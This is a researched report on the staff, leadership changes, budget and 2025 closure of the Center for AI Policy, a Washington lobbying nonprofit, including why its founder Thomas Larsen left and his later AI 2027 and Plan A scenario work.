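# Center for AI Policy: staff, leadership and departures, 2023–2025

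## What CAIP was and how its team changed from 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws on the most advanced AI systems. It launched in June 2023 and ran out of money in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, led it for most of that time, and much of what outsiders know about its staffing comes from an appeal for donations that he published in May 2025. In it, he described CAIP's main request to Congress, which was to require private auditors to audit the safety of frontier models and let a small federal office check the audits and block a model's release if an audit did not satisfy it. CAIP included this proposal in the Responsible AI Act, a complete draft bill for lawmakers to adopt or borrow from. The bill also covered civil liability, the monitoring of large data centres and chip sales, and emergency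 powers over AI systems that escape human control. CAIP published the first edition in April 2024 and a second a year later, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy to appeal to Republicans.

CAIP had 501(c)(4) status, a form of US tax exemption that permits unlimited lobbying but gives donors no tax deduction. It could therefore endorse candidates and tell congressional aides exactly which bill to support. This work required people who knew how Congress works, and Green-Lowe wrote that they were hard to find among people already worried about AI, who tended to be philosophers and computer scientists. Congressional offices also asked CAIP which part of the public it represented and what other groups thought of its bill. To answer, it needed grassroots organisers, who mobilise ordinary constituents, and "grasstops" organisers, who build ties with the leaders of other organisations.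 On its website, CAIP nonetheless called itself a "research organization" with a small team of former AI researchers and policy professionals. Its money came mainly from individual donors, with seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. It refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware.

### The founding team, June to autumn 2023

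By Green-Lowe's account, CAIP began with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It announced itself publicly in August 2023, but the two versions of the announcement list different teams. One lists Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, as executive director; Green-Lowe as legislative director; Jakub Kraus, who had a computer science background, as operations director; and Olivia Jimenez, who had worked on AI policy and on building up the field, as chief of staff. The other lists Larsen as CEO and Kraus as COO, and omits Jimenez. The change in titles hardly matters, since an executive director and a CEO do the same job in an organisation of this size. Omitting Jimenez changes the headcount, and Green-Lowe's figure of four for June agrees with the longer list.

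The two versions also list different job openings. The four-name version lists a communications director and a government affairs director, who would plan and carry out the strategy for passing legislation, with applications due by 30 October 2023. The three-name version lists a communications director and an AI policy analyst. In it, CAIP warned that it was still raising money and did not know how many people it could recruit. The founders thought they were already strong at developing policy, but wanted "more advocacy, policy, and DC experience" to get it passed. They estimated that about $150,000 would pay for one full-time hire. Their first funds had come from Lightspeed Grants and private donors.

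Readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, soon questioned the first half of that self-assessment. CAIP had claimed that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. However, its draft definition of frontier AI covered any model trained on more than a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and any model scoring above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Commenters pointed out that many openly released models from the previous six months had already passed the trillion-token mark. CAIP replied that the law needed a concrete definition and that it had set the test threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open model. This did not answer the objection, because the token rule covered Llama 2 anyway. CAIP also said that it was still consulting developers at small companies. The exchange suggests that the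 founding team's inexperience extended beyond Capitol Hill, although a public argument over a first draft is thin evidence about anyone's competence.

It is less clear how long the founders remained volunteers. Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP "originally hired" him as legislative director, and the August announcement distinguished the named team from "several volunteers" who supported it. The founders may have started unpaid in June and been paid once grant money arrived, but Green-Lowe did not give a date.

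Green-Lowe's registration as a lobbyist for CAIP took effect on 14 July 2023 and Kraus's on 1 August, so two of the four founders were registered to lobby before or around the time of the announcement. Kraus's entry in *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of federal disclosures, lists no earlier government post of the kind lobbyists must declare. It lists one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, and a third-quarter report followed by a termination. CAIP's registration in its own name took effect on 20 November 2023, which suggests that it was consolidating its lobbying as its first professional staff arrived.

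A second entry, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, may concern CAIP. It lists outside lobbyists who registered for a client of that name, filed reports for a third and a fourth quarter, and then ended the engagement. They included a former chief of staff to two House members. If the client was CAIP, its founders had hired people with experience they lacked. But only the similar name in the entry connects the two, so the lobbyists should not be included in any count of CAIP's team.

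### First professional hires and a smaller team, winter 2023 to autumn 2024

CAIP made its first few professional hires in winter 2023. According to Green-Lowe, much of the original team quit shortly afterwards for other projects, leaving the organisation short-staffed again. Larsen was one of those who left. A former colleague later wrote that two unnamed founding team members had left early partly because of differing visions of how best to advance CAIP's mission. Of the four people in the longer announcement, Green-Lowe and Kraus were still on staff in May 2025 and Larsen and Jimenez were not. "Much of the original team" therefore means two of the four, unless Green-Lowe was also counting helpers whom the announcement did not name.

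Green-Lowe took over as executive director but kept his old job. He continued to write and edit the model legislation and review other people's bills, while also managing the team, recruiting staff and writing every fundraising application. He had to raise money before he could hire anyone. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, so a very small staff produced the first edition of its bill, which came out in April 2024.

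The Center for AI Policy's new recruits had a different background from its founders. In mid-2023, CAIP was a group of technically minded people looking for someone who knew Washington. By July 2024, it had a government relations director and was advertising for a second. Candidates needed at least five years of professional experience, including two on Capitol Hill, and a strong network of political contacts, including some in business. They needed only enough technical knowledge to explain, for instance, why neural networks are a black box and why this matters for policy. CAIP already had computer scientists to handle the details.

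The number of lobbying disclosures for each person fits this order of arrival. Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying filings, attributed eight disclosures to Kate Forscey, a former adviser to a House member, and five to Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years. Lobbying reports are quarterly, so the difference suggests that Forscey started roughly nine months before Waldrip, though registrations or amended reports could make this estimate wrong by a quarter or so.

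### Growth to ten, October 2024 to January 2025

The Center for AI Policy's first staff member whose main job was raising money, a director of development, joined in October 2024. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, the center's funding request from late 2024, listed the post and named a five-person advocacy team: Green-Lowe, government affairs director Forscey, government relations director Waldrip, external affairs director Mark Reddish and national advocacy coordinator Iván Torres. CAIP said it had hired most of this team in the previous year. It also said its existing funds might last only through the first quarter of 2025.

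The team reached its full size of ten in January 2025, about nineteen months after the launch and five months before the money ran out. Green-Lowe put the average over CAIP's life at about six full-time equivalents. That is plausible, since four or five people in the first year, seven or so in the second half of 2024 and ten from January to May 2025 would average a little over six. The figure for late 2024 is an assumption, because he gave no number for those months.

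His staff list in the May 2025 appeal is also consistent with ten full-time posts. It has twelve names, but one is a research fellow, apparently the part-time junior fellow he mentioned elsewhere in the appeal, and another is an operations manager from CANOE Collective, which seems to have been an outside firm. The other ten include a communications director who had resigned earlier that month.

| Stage | Headcount | Leader | Skills present | Skills missing |
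|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to autumn 2023 | Four, at first all volunteers | Larsen | AI safety research, law, computer science, field building | Political experience, press work |
| Winter 2023 to mid-2024 | Five or fewer full-time for most of the period | Larsen, then Green-Lowe | Legislative drafting, computer science, first experienced lobbyist | Second lobbyist, fundraiser |
| Late 2024 | Between five and ten | Green-Lowe | Lobbying, outreach to other groups, grassroots organising, fundraising from October | Some posts still unfilled |
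| January to May 2025 | Ten | Green-Lowe | Lobbying, policy analysis, technical research, press, organising, fundraising | Communications director from May |

The headcounts in the table come mainly from Green-Lowe. Lobbying disclosures can confirm only some of them, because they list lobbyists and lobbying costs but leave out researchers, writers and organisers. For the second quarter of 2025, Legis1 listed three in-house lobbyists: Waldrip, Forscey and Green-Lowe. That matches Green-Lowe's description of two lobbyists covering Congress under an executive director who also took part. The cumulative spending figures are much less reliable. Legis1 gave $531,720 over eight filings on one page and $483,720 over nine on another, and the second page lists a higher figure for Forscey alone than for the whole organisation. The quarterly amounts look more usable. CAIP reported $77,591 of lobbying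 for the first quarter of 2025, about a fifth of three months' costs at the budget Green-Lowe gave in May, so most of the payroll went on work that does not count as lobbying in the disclosures.

### The end of the money, May to September 2025

In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe reported that CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and a bare minimum budget of $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. He wrote that without new donations, CAIP could operate only until the end of May and would then lay off the entire team. The remaining cash would pay for accumulated leave, unforeseen expenses and an operations manager to shut the corporation down in an orderly way. Some staff were already looking for other jobs with his encouragement. He attributed the shortfall to CAIP's funding suddenly falling by more than half after established AI safety funders declined to support it in 2025.

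He listed five possible sources of emergency funding, but the timing was wrong for nearly all of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants on AI risk, would not announce its decisions until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, would probably not pay out until September or October, and had said that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application, and any money from it would arrive towards the end of the year. A private donor had pledged support for a new 501(c)(3) partner organisation, but its paperwork was held up at the tax authority. The fifth was a crowdfunding request for a single project on chemical and biological risks, which was competing with dozens of others. Even if all five had provided close to the most he hoped for, the money would barely have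 covered 2025 and would have left nothing for 2026.

Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the organisation was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". In what he called the team's "last normal week", his colleagues finished an estimate of what the model legislation would cost the public and private sectors, an article on evaluating AI systems and a final podcast episode. He thought CAIP might still support some small projects and did not rule out a revival if new donors appeared, but he called it "essentially closed for the foreseeable future". The issue almost certainly dates from 28 May 2025 or later, because Kraus cited the $39.1 billion in data-centre revenue that NVIDIA reported that day.

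The layoffs therefore most likely took effect at the end of May or in early June 2025, as Green-Lowe had warned, but neither he nor Kraus gave an exact date. CAIP reported $74,165 in lobbying costs for April to June, according to Legis1, almost as much as in the first quarter. Two months at the earlier rate would have cost about $52,000, so the lobbyists may have stayed into June. A busy final push in May, or leave payments booked as lobbying costs, could also explain the spending. In September 2025, about three months after the team had left, a former staff member published a notice that CAIP was "no more".

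## Why Thomas Larsen left and what he did next

Thomas Larsen, the first head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), left about a year before it closed. He had come to politics from technical research. *Thomas Larsen*, a short biography on CAIP's website, lists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a contract with OpenAI. MIRI is a California nonprofit known for its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended.

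### What he argued for at CAIP

Larsen announced CAIP on 28 August 2023 in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, which described its aim in unusually blunt terms. He wrote that CAIP wanted to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. A new federal authority would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. He thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and he promised that CAIP would tell policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. He also hoped to pass a law during the current "policy window", while the subject had Congress's attention. The four-name version of the announcement, probably the later one, is milder. It omits the stop button and refers to catastrophic risk instead of extinction.

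He made a fuller case on 18 October 2023 in a written comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the US government. Larsen (2023) wrote that there was a significant chance of AI posing serious threats to national security in the next 3–10 years (2026 to 2033). His main evidence was that the computing power used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would use about 74 times as much computing power after three years and about 1.7 million times as much after ten. He added that AI was already automating parts of AI research and that better products would attract more investment, so progress could speed itself up. He acknowledged that past forecasts had been wrong in both directions, and concluded only that nobody should be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away.

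The comment proposed controls on chips, AI companies and development abroad. The government would start with a registry of advanced AI chips, recording each chip's location, owner, use and cluster size. Larsen began with chips because computing power is hard to obtain and necessary for building a powerful system. Companies would then need a licence from a federal office before developing or deploying a new frontier model, and the office would decide whether their safety and security plans matched the expected risks. In a clear national security emergency, the office could pause dangerous projects until safeguards were in place. Abroad, the US would seek an agreement not to develop smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety techniques existed, and would use export controls to deny advanced chips to countries that refused. Larsen did not think companies' voluntary standards could replace these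 controls, since some companies would not adopt them and all had a financial incentive to keep scaling.

One commenter on the LessWrong announcement pointed out that the licensing threshold would have to keep falling to catch dangerous models as algorithms improved. If a training run becomes dangerous at 10^27 operations with today's methods, and better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, then a run of about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the size, would be equally dangerous ten years later. The commenter expected the plan to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, which was awkward given CAIP's assurances to developers. A rule narrow enough to pass more easily would soon miss dangerous models, and broadening it would create many more opponents.

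CAIP kept much of this programme after Larsen left, although it relied on private audits for much of the work he had assigned to a licensing office. In May 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but was not advocating one. CAIP's published proposals therefore show no sharp change in policy that would explain Larsen's departure.

### The accounts of his departure

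Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. The only detailed public explanation of his motives comes from a colleague, Green-Lowe, who prefaced it with "As I understand it". Green-Lowe gave this explanation in the comments on his own May 2025 appeal, after a reader asked why major donors had declined to fund CAIP.

According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected. Green-Lowe did not describe a particular setback, but the claim fits the circumstances. Larsen had hoped to pass a major law during a brief period of interest in AI, with a founding team that had never worked in politics.

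Green-Lowe also wrote that Larsen was frustrated because CAIP was not powerful enough to accomplish its mission in the short time he expected before companies deployed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. CAIP was small. Impala, a website that compiles data on US nonprofits, lists CAIP's income as $673,200 and its spending as $301,500 in what appears to be its first tax return. Larsen had told the advisory committee that a large training run cost $100 million, so CAIP's spending over that period was about 0.3% of the cost of one run. CAIP also left more than half of its income unspent. A new organisation needs some reserve, but the surplus suggests that a shortage of experienced people may have held CAIP back as much as a shortage of money.

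Green-Lowe agreed with Larsen that CAIP would most likely fail. He thought its mission was very ambitious for its resources, but worth attempting because even a small chance of success was so valuable. They therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about what to do given those odds. Green-Lowe's argument is a reason for someone to run CAIP, but a weaker reason for Larsen to do so if he could help more elsewhere.

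Green-Lowe wrote that Larsen wanted to do research, longform writing and forecasting, and did not think this work fit CAIP's day-to-day needs well. The head of a small lobbying group has to recruit and manage staff, raise money, and spend much of the remaining time with politicians' aides.

Green-Lowe had worked with Larsen since the launch and was well placed to know his reasons. But he was also trying to save CAIP, and a founder's preference for other work would worry donors less than a serious fault in the organisation, so his point about skills calls for some caution. The complaint that CAIP was too weak calls for less, because Green-Lowe had no obvious motive to invent it.

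Green-Lowe later described Larsen's departure differently. A commenter had argued that funders should not abandon a working organisation because one person lost belief in his work, which "happens all the time mostly for private reasons". Green-Lowe praised the comment and summarised the story as Larsen having lost interest, "mostly for private reasons". The commenter had used the phrase about people who lose belief in their work generally, and claimed no inside knowledge of Larsen's decision. Green-Lowe did not say what he meant by it or how it related to the three work-related reasons he had already given. His earlier, more specific account deserves more weight.

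The former colleague claimed that differing visions had contributed to two founders' early departures, but Green-Lowe's account mentions no disagreement within the team. The colleague thought CAIP had lacked a clear direction and did not describe the competing visions or name the founders. Both accounts could be true, but neither confirms the other.

Larsen does not appear to have explained publicly why he left. His later interviews are mostly about forecasts. The episode notes for The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027)*, a podcast interview, cover the case for superintelligence arriving soon and his pessimism about whether anyone will handle its risks in time, but do not mention CAIP. *Thomas Larsen*, a biography published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, credits him with founding CAIP but gives no date or reason for his departure.

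### AI 2027 and Plan A

Larsen next became known for his work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In April 2025, about a year after leaving CAIP, Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows AI development to superintelligence within a few years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 article on the group's later work, reports that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. The article summarizes its ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

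In a question-and-answer session with the *AI 2027* team on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader complained that the scenario had left people in despair instead of persuading them to act. A team member replied that one of the group's next projects would be a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies, and pointed to the scenario's alternative ending, in which developers slow down and rebuild their AI in a safer way.

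The recommendations appeared as *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, in the week after the 250th anniversary of American independence (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Tremlett's EA Forum post *AI 2040* (2026) lists Larsen first among six authors. The AI Futures Project calls him the lead author and lists him as one of its two research leads. It describes Plan A as a scenario "illustrating our recommendation to US policymakers".

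The AI Futures Project announced Plan A in *AI 2040*, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and saying it had taken up most of the group's time for a year. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The extra decade goes into solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

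Much of Plan A resembles what Larsen wanted in 2023. At CAIP he argued that governments would need to hold back unsafe AI for several years, that countries should agree not to build smarter-than-human systems until they knew how to make them safe, and that the state should know where the chips were. Plan A's delay is much longer, though, and China takes part in the deal, whereas the 2023 comment focused on export controls against countries that would not cooperate. The scenario's 2030 date also falls within the 3–10 year window he gave the advisory committee, although that estimate was for serious threats to national security, not superintelligence as such.

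Larsen's later career fits Green-Lowe's description of the work he preferred. *AI 2027* and Plan A both required research, forecasting and long-form writing, and Larsen's colleagues at the AI Futures Project handle hiring, press and operations. However, Green-Lowe wrote his account after *AI 2027* came out, so he may have chosen those three skills partly because he knew what Larsen had done next. Plan A is better evidence because it came out more than a year after the account.

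The claim that Larsen found politics more difficult than expected is harder to test. If he did, he still thought governments mattered, since Plan A depends on them doing something far more ambitious than passing CAIP's bill. But he changed his method. The AI Futures Project tries to influence policy by publishing ideas that officials and the public may take up. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, a status that restricts lobbying, and nobody on its published team list has lobbying as their job.

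Some readers doubted that this would work. One of the first people to reply to Tremlett's post said they had always struggled to understand who such scenarios were for. A commenter on the group's announcement admired the detail but thought the politics underdeveloped. The commenter objected that Plan A seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government simply takes over the AI companies. These are individual readers' objections, but they concern the same difficulty Larsen is said to have faced at CAIP, which is that a plan can be clear about what governments should do without giving politicians a reason to do it.

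### Olivia Jimenez and the board

Much less is public about Olivia Jimenez, whom the four-name announcement listed as chief of staff. The Center for AI Policy's biography of her, *Olivia Jimenez*, mentions AI policy experience in industry and government and programmes she led to build up AI safety research at US and Indian universities. It is unclear when she started. If the four-name announcement is the later one, she may have joined or received her title after 28 August 2023, though Green-Lowe's recollection of a four-person team in June suggests she started earlier.

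Neither Olivia Jimenez nor CAIP seems to have published a date or reason for her departure. Her Institute for Progress profile, *Olivia Jimenez*, lists her as communications manager at the Washington think tank. Before that, she led special projects and headhunting at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The profile does not mention CAIP.

She and Larsen may both also have been on CAIP's board, since the web addresses of their CAIP biographies contain "bod", a common abbreviation for "board of directors". The evidence is stronger for Larsen, whom Impala lists as a board member along with Nate Soares and Jeffrey Ladish. Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*, an index of nonprofit tax returns, supports part of that list. It shows Soares as an unpaid CAIP board member working two hours a week in the 2023 tax year. The index matches people by name alone, but a mix-up is unlikely because it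 also lists Soares as president of MIRI, Larsen's former employer.

Larsen therefore probably sat on the board while he ran CAIP. He may have kept the seat after the spring of 2024, in which case he left his job but remained connected to the organization. Jimenez is not on Impala's list, and the web address is almost the only evidence that she was on the board. She could have joined after the period the tax return covers. CAIP's reference to her experience in government would fit a later start if it meant her post at the UK institute, but she may have had an earlier government job that her current employer does not list.

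## The team Jason Green-Lowe built and his case for it

Jason Green-Lowe had never held a formal leadership post before he took over CAIP from Larsen in 2024. After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, he worked for small firms whose clients were suing over injuries, dismissals and evictions. He also advised homeless shelters on the federal rules attached to their funding, and built statistical models to predict house prices, fines and election results. He wrote that he could explain neural networks to policymakers because he had coded them himself. He had also been an effective altruist for 15 years, and that movement supplies much of the money for AI safety.

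Both legal jobs influenced the way he wrote CAIP's model bill. As a litigator he had seen how many loopholes can keep a law from producing a just result, and he tried to close them in advance. If a developer, a maker of plug-ins and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, the bill would make each of them liable for all the damage, so a developer could not escape liability by passing the risky work to a partner with no money. His years with the shelters had taught him to dislike red tape, so the bill's reporting rule for chip sellers covered only wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.

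Green-Lowe learned to manage on the job, with help from several books and an executive coach. He described his staff's feedback as overwhelmingly positive, but admitted that it is hard to tell when employees are flattering the boss.

Until October 2024, Green-Lowe had to fit recruiting around drafting, management and fundraising. He estimated that in 2024 it took about 80 hours to find and recruit one employee, and about one hour to raise that person's salary for the year. At that rate, recruiting the seven full-time staff who joined after the founders and the first lobbyist would have taken 560 hours, or fourteen working weeks. He was also CAIP's most visible writer. His staff page on the Center for AI Policy's site, *Jason Green-Lowe*, lists more than 60 articles, statements and policy comments between April 2024 and April 2025, eleven of them from September 2024 alone, though colleagues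 may have drafted some of the press releases.

Green-Lowe is now a senior research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Jason Green-Lowe*, he helps participants choose research that suits them and particularly enjoys making policy research more useful. The move is a little surprising, since in May 2025 he was urging donors to spend more on advocacy and less on research. But he had also complained that much policy research never reached anyone who could act on it, and the MATS job lets him work on that problem.

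### Hiring from both sides

Few people knew both AI safety and Capitol Hill, so Green-Lowe hired people who knew one or the other and had them teach each other. The AI safety people would learn how to advocate, and the experienced advocates would learn why AI was dangerous and how to explain it.

There is a good case for combining AI specialists and professional lobbyists on one team. AI specialists alone may know which law they want but never get past an introductory meeting, while lobbyists alone may get plenty of meetings but use them to push whichever bill is easiest to pass, because they can't tell which clauses matter for safety. CAIP wanted to influence Congress within a few years, so it could not realistically wait for candidates with both skills. The two groups also had to share what they knew, since a lobbyist has to answer an aide's questions on the spot.

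*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), by CAIP research fellow Tristan Williams, reports similar advice from outside the organization. Williams asked someone familiar with the field what a successor to CAIP would need. The person recommended a leader with a record of moving policy in Washington or influencing public debate, ideally with management experience, and preferably two people who had the necessary strengths between them. The same person thought a newcomer might learn enough about catastrophic risk in a few months. If that is right, Green-Lowe's exchange was unequal, because a lobbyist can learn the main arguments about AI much faster than a computer scientist can build ten years of political contacts.

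Green-Lowe said the cross-training had made excellent progress. There is more evidence that the advocates learned about AI than that the AI specialists learned advocacy. Mark Reddish, a telecommunications lawyer, produced a research paper on methods for explaining AI decisions in September 2024, less than two months after his first article for CAIP. But Legis1 named only Green-Lowe and two people with long Washington careers as CAIP's lobbyists in 2025, and Williams wrote that he had not met many congressional staffers himself. The law does not require people to register as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying, so the technical staff may have gone to some meetings, but they seem to have contributed mainly by writing.

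### The team in spring 2025

The government relations team had links to both parties. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida, and had worked for the House transportation committee, where he helped regulate self-driving vehicles and investigate federal disaster responses. He then ran congressional affairs for a drone delivery company. At CAIP he presented the 2024 action plan, a set of more modest proposals on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. The plan appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Brian Waldrip*.

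Kate Forscey had been a technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. She had directed legislative affairs for a wireless industry association and argued for net neutrality and privacy laws at Public Knowledge, an advocacy group. Her articles for CAIP are collected in the Center for AI Policy's *Kate Forscey*. In one from January 2025, she urged Congress to renew its bipartisan AI task force. CyberScoop's *Kate Forscey*, an undated biography, lists her as the founder of a firm named KRF Strategies. It does not mention CAIP and may well describe her work before she joined.

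Reddish, the external affairs director, came from APCO International, a trade association for emergency call centres and first responders. He handled relations with other organisations, and in March 2025 he published a list of eight AI safety ideas that already had broad support among them. Green-Lowe wrote that all three members of this team had at least a decade of experience "working on Capitol Hill". For Reddish, that must mean dealing with Congress from outside, because none of the jobs Green-Lowe listed for him was in Congress, and the Center for AI Policy's *Mark Reddish* describes his decade of experience as advocacy and policy work on telecommunications and public safety.

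Claudia Wilson, who worked on policy, had a master's in public policy from Yale and had worked for Boston Consulting Group and the OECD, an international economic organisation. She estimated what CAIP's bill would cost companies and the government, and wrote reports on open-source AI and competition with China. The Center for AI Policy's *Claudia Wilson* dates her last report, on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, to 19 June 2025, about three weeks after what Kraus had called CAIP's last normal week.

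Joe Kwon, the technical policy analyst, had a computer science degree from Yale and four years of research experience with MIT and UC Berkeley, partly on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The Center for AI Policy's *Joe Kwon* also lists work as a research engineer at LG. He helped decide which AI systems the bill should cover, the question that had embarrassed the founders in 2023, and wrote a report on governing AI agents. He now works on standards for safe AI development at Guidelight AI Standards, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, which also lists earlier work with the research groups GovAI and Forethought.

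Williams had worked for Conjecture, an AI company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. CAIP gave staffers his reports at its congressional briefings. One of his last tasks was to assemble CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar organisation.

Marc Ross, the communications director, had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, the US-China Business Council, and Microsoft during its antitrust fight in 2000. Green-Lowe called him a former professor of American politics at George Washington University, but the Center for AI Policy's *Marc Ross* says he was an adjunct professor of globalization. Ross resigned in May 2025 to write a book on globalization. Green-Lowe credited him with the staff's "fearless, friendly engagement with the press".

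Jakub Kraus, the other remaining founder, had helped write a widely used introductory course on AI safety and done research for the Center for AI Safety. As technical content lead, he started CAIP's newsletter and podcast and ran many of its events. When CAIP closed, Kraus hoped to keep writing similar analysis in a personal capacity.

Iván Torres had spent more than fifteen years as a community organiser, and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put him in charge of mobilising the public, according to its page *Iván Torres*. CAIP's first in-person grassroots event, in February 2025, brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staffers. By May, CAIP's network had grown to 25 colleges, and it planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

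Marta Sikorski Martin had more than a decade of experience as a grants manager and policy analyst, including work on nuclear risk at the Center for European Policy Analysis. She was probably the director of development, since Green-Lowe named no other fundraiser. Kristina Banks of CANOE Collective handled accounting, personnel and administration.

### Ten posts and $1.6 million a year

Green-Lowe and his team filled CAIP's ten full-time posts, not counting Williams, who was probably the part-time research fellow, and Banks, who seems to have been an outside contractor. Ross's resignation left nine of those posts filled, but the budget still covered all ten because Green-Lowe intended to replace him.

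Of the Center for AI Policy's $1.6 million annual budget, events took about 3%, office space 2% and other administration 2%. That left roughly $1.49 million for salaries and health insurance, or $149,000 for each of ten people. If health insurance cost $10,000 a person and CAIP paid the usual 7.65% employer's payroll tax, the average salary would have been about $129,000, and less once Williams and Banks had been paid. This fits CAIP's advertised range of $100,000 to $140,000 for a lobbyist with at least five years' experience.

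Green-Lowe thought these salaries were already well below the market rate for such an experienced team in Washington, but he gave no figures for what comparable groups paid. His budget allowed for no raises, bonuses or inflation. CAIP had tried offering less in 2024, and he wrote that the candidates it attracted "tended to have serious and obvious problems". His point about other spending is easier to accept, since eliminating events, office space and administration would have saved only about $112,000 a year, less than one month's costs.

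He also argued that no post could be cut without damaging the others. Two lobbyists covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, so losing one would mean neglecting important offices. The lobbyists needed support from a policy expert, a technical expert, a grassroots organiser, a communications director and someone to deal with other organisations. The whole team needed a manager and some administrative help. CAIP had tried going without some of these roles, and it lost credibility when congressional offices asked questions that nobody on staff was assigned to answer. He was willing to drop the part-time fellow, but that would save little. He thought the fundraiser would bring in more than she cost.

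This argument covers everyone on the staff list except Kraus, whose newsletter and podcast work does not appear among the essential roles or the possible savings. But cutting that post would have kept the center running for only about five more weeks. With funding down by more than half, the realistic alternative was a team of about five.

CAIP had already worked at that size in its first year, so Green-Lowe's claim is better understood to mean that a smaller CAIP would have been a poor lobbying group. Williams's account supports him. He wrote that the vast majority of CAIP's meetings with Congress took place in its second year, when the team was larger. He also thought an organisation like CAIP needs a wider range of skills than a typical research group before it can work at all.

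### The output he offered as evidence

By May 2025, Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the mainstream press. CAIP had also published 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters, 16 podcast episodes and 14 research papers, and sent 13 formal submissions to government agencies. He thought this was a lot for a small team that kept changing.

The number of meetings is the most important figure because CAIP existed to persuade Congress. If four-fifths of the meetings took place in the second year, CAIP held about 27 a month that year, or roughly three a week for each lobbyist. That is a respectable pace alongside briefings, receptions and writing.

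But the total of 406 meetings is hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's statement that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At four meetings a year each, that total would cover only about 100 people, even if CAIP had held all the meetings in a single year. Either few congressional offices had anyone responsible for AI, or CAIP met many of these people less often than he suggested. The 535 members he cited in his argument against cuts are therefore a better measure of the task than of the work his lobbyists were doing.

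A count of meetings shows that a team is active and can get appointments, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because humouring them is easier than refusing. But he said CAIP often had repeat meetings with senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee lawyers, who came to it for advice. Such meetings would be much better evidence of influence than the total, but he did not say how many of the 406 were of this kind.

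The three accepted edits are better evidence of quality. In each case, a congressional office changed its own draft bill at CAIP's suggestion, and an aide has to think a suggestion is useful before putting it in a bill. Green-Lowe described the changes as, for example, giving a safety office more power or protecting the financial independence of safety officials. A mixed team should also be good at this work, since it takes someone an office trusts with a draft and someone who can see what is wrong with it. However, Green-Lowe reviewed outside bills himself, so the edits may reflect his ability more than his staff's. He did not name the offices, because doing so would break Washington's norms. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

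Williams listed the same three edits and many of the same achievements, but his account follows Green-Lowe's so closely that it adds little independent support. He was more cautious about CAIP's impact, writing that "we don't really know". Green-Lowe believed that CAIP had helped turn hostile press coverage of AI safety groups into support. Williams repeated the claim, but added that one reader of his draft had a fairly convincing alternative explanation: journalists had turned their attention to the AI industry once they saw that it had more influence over policy.

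A government relations professional who had met Green-Lowe in 2024, but said they had never worked with CAIP, commented on his appeal that he had put together "a strong, experienced team". Most of the large AI safety funders were less convinced. Green-Lowe wrote that those who turned him down gave no specific criticism of CAIP's work. He later added that some donors eventually called other organisations more cost-effective, but would not say which results those groups achieved more cheaply or how they had measured them. He said he would probably have accepted the decision if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. He did not compare CAIP's own figures with the meetings, edits and budgets of any similar group, so they could not show whether CAIP was more or less cost-effective.

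## Whether hiring mistakes and departures weakened CAIP

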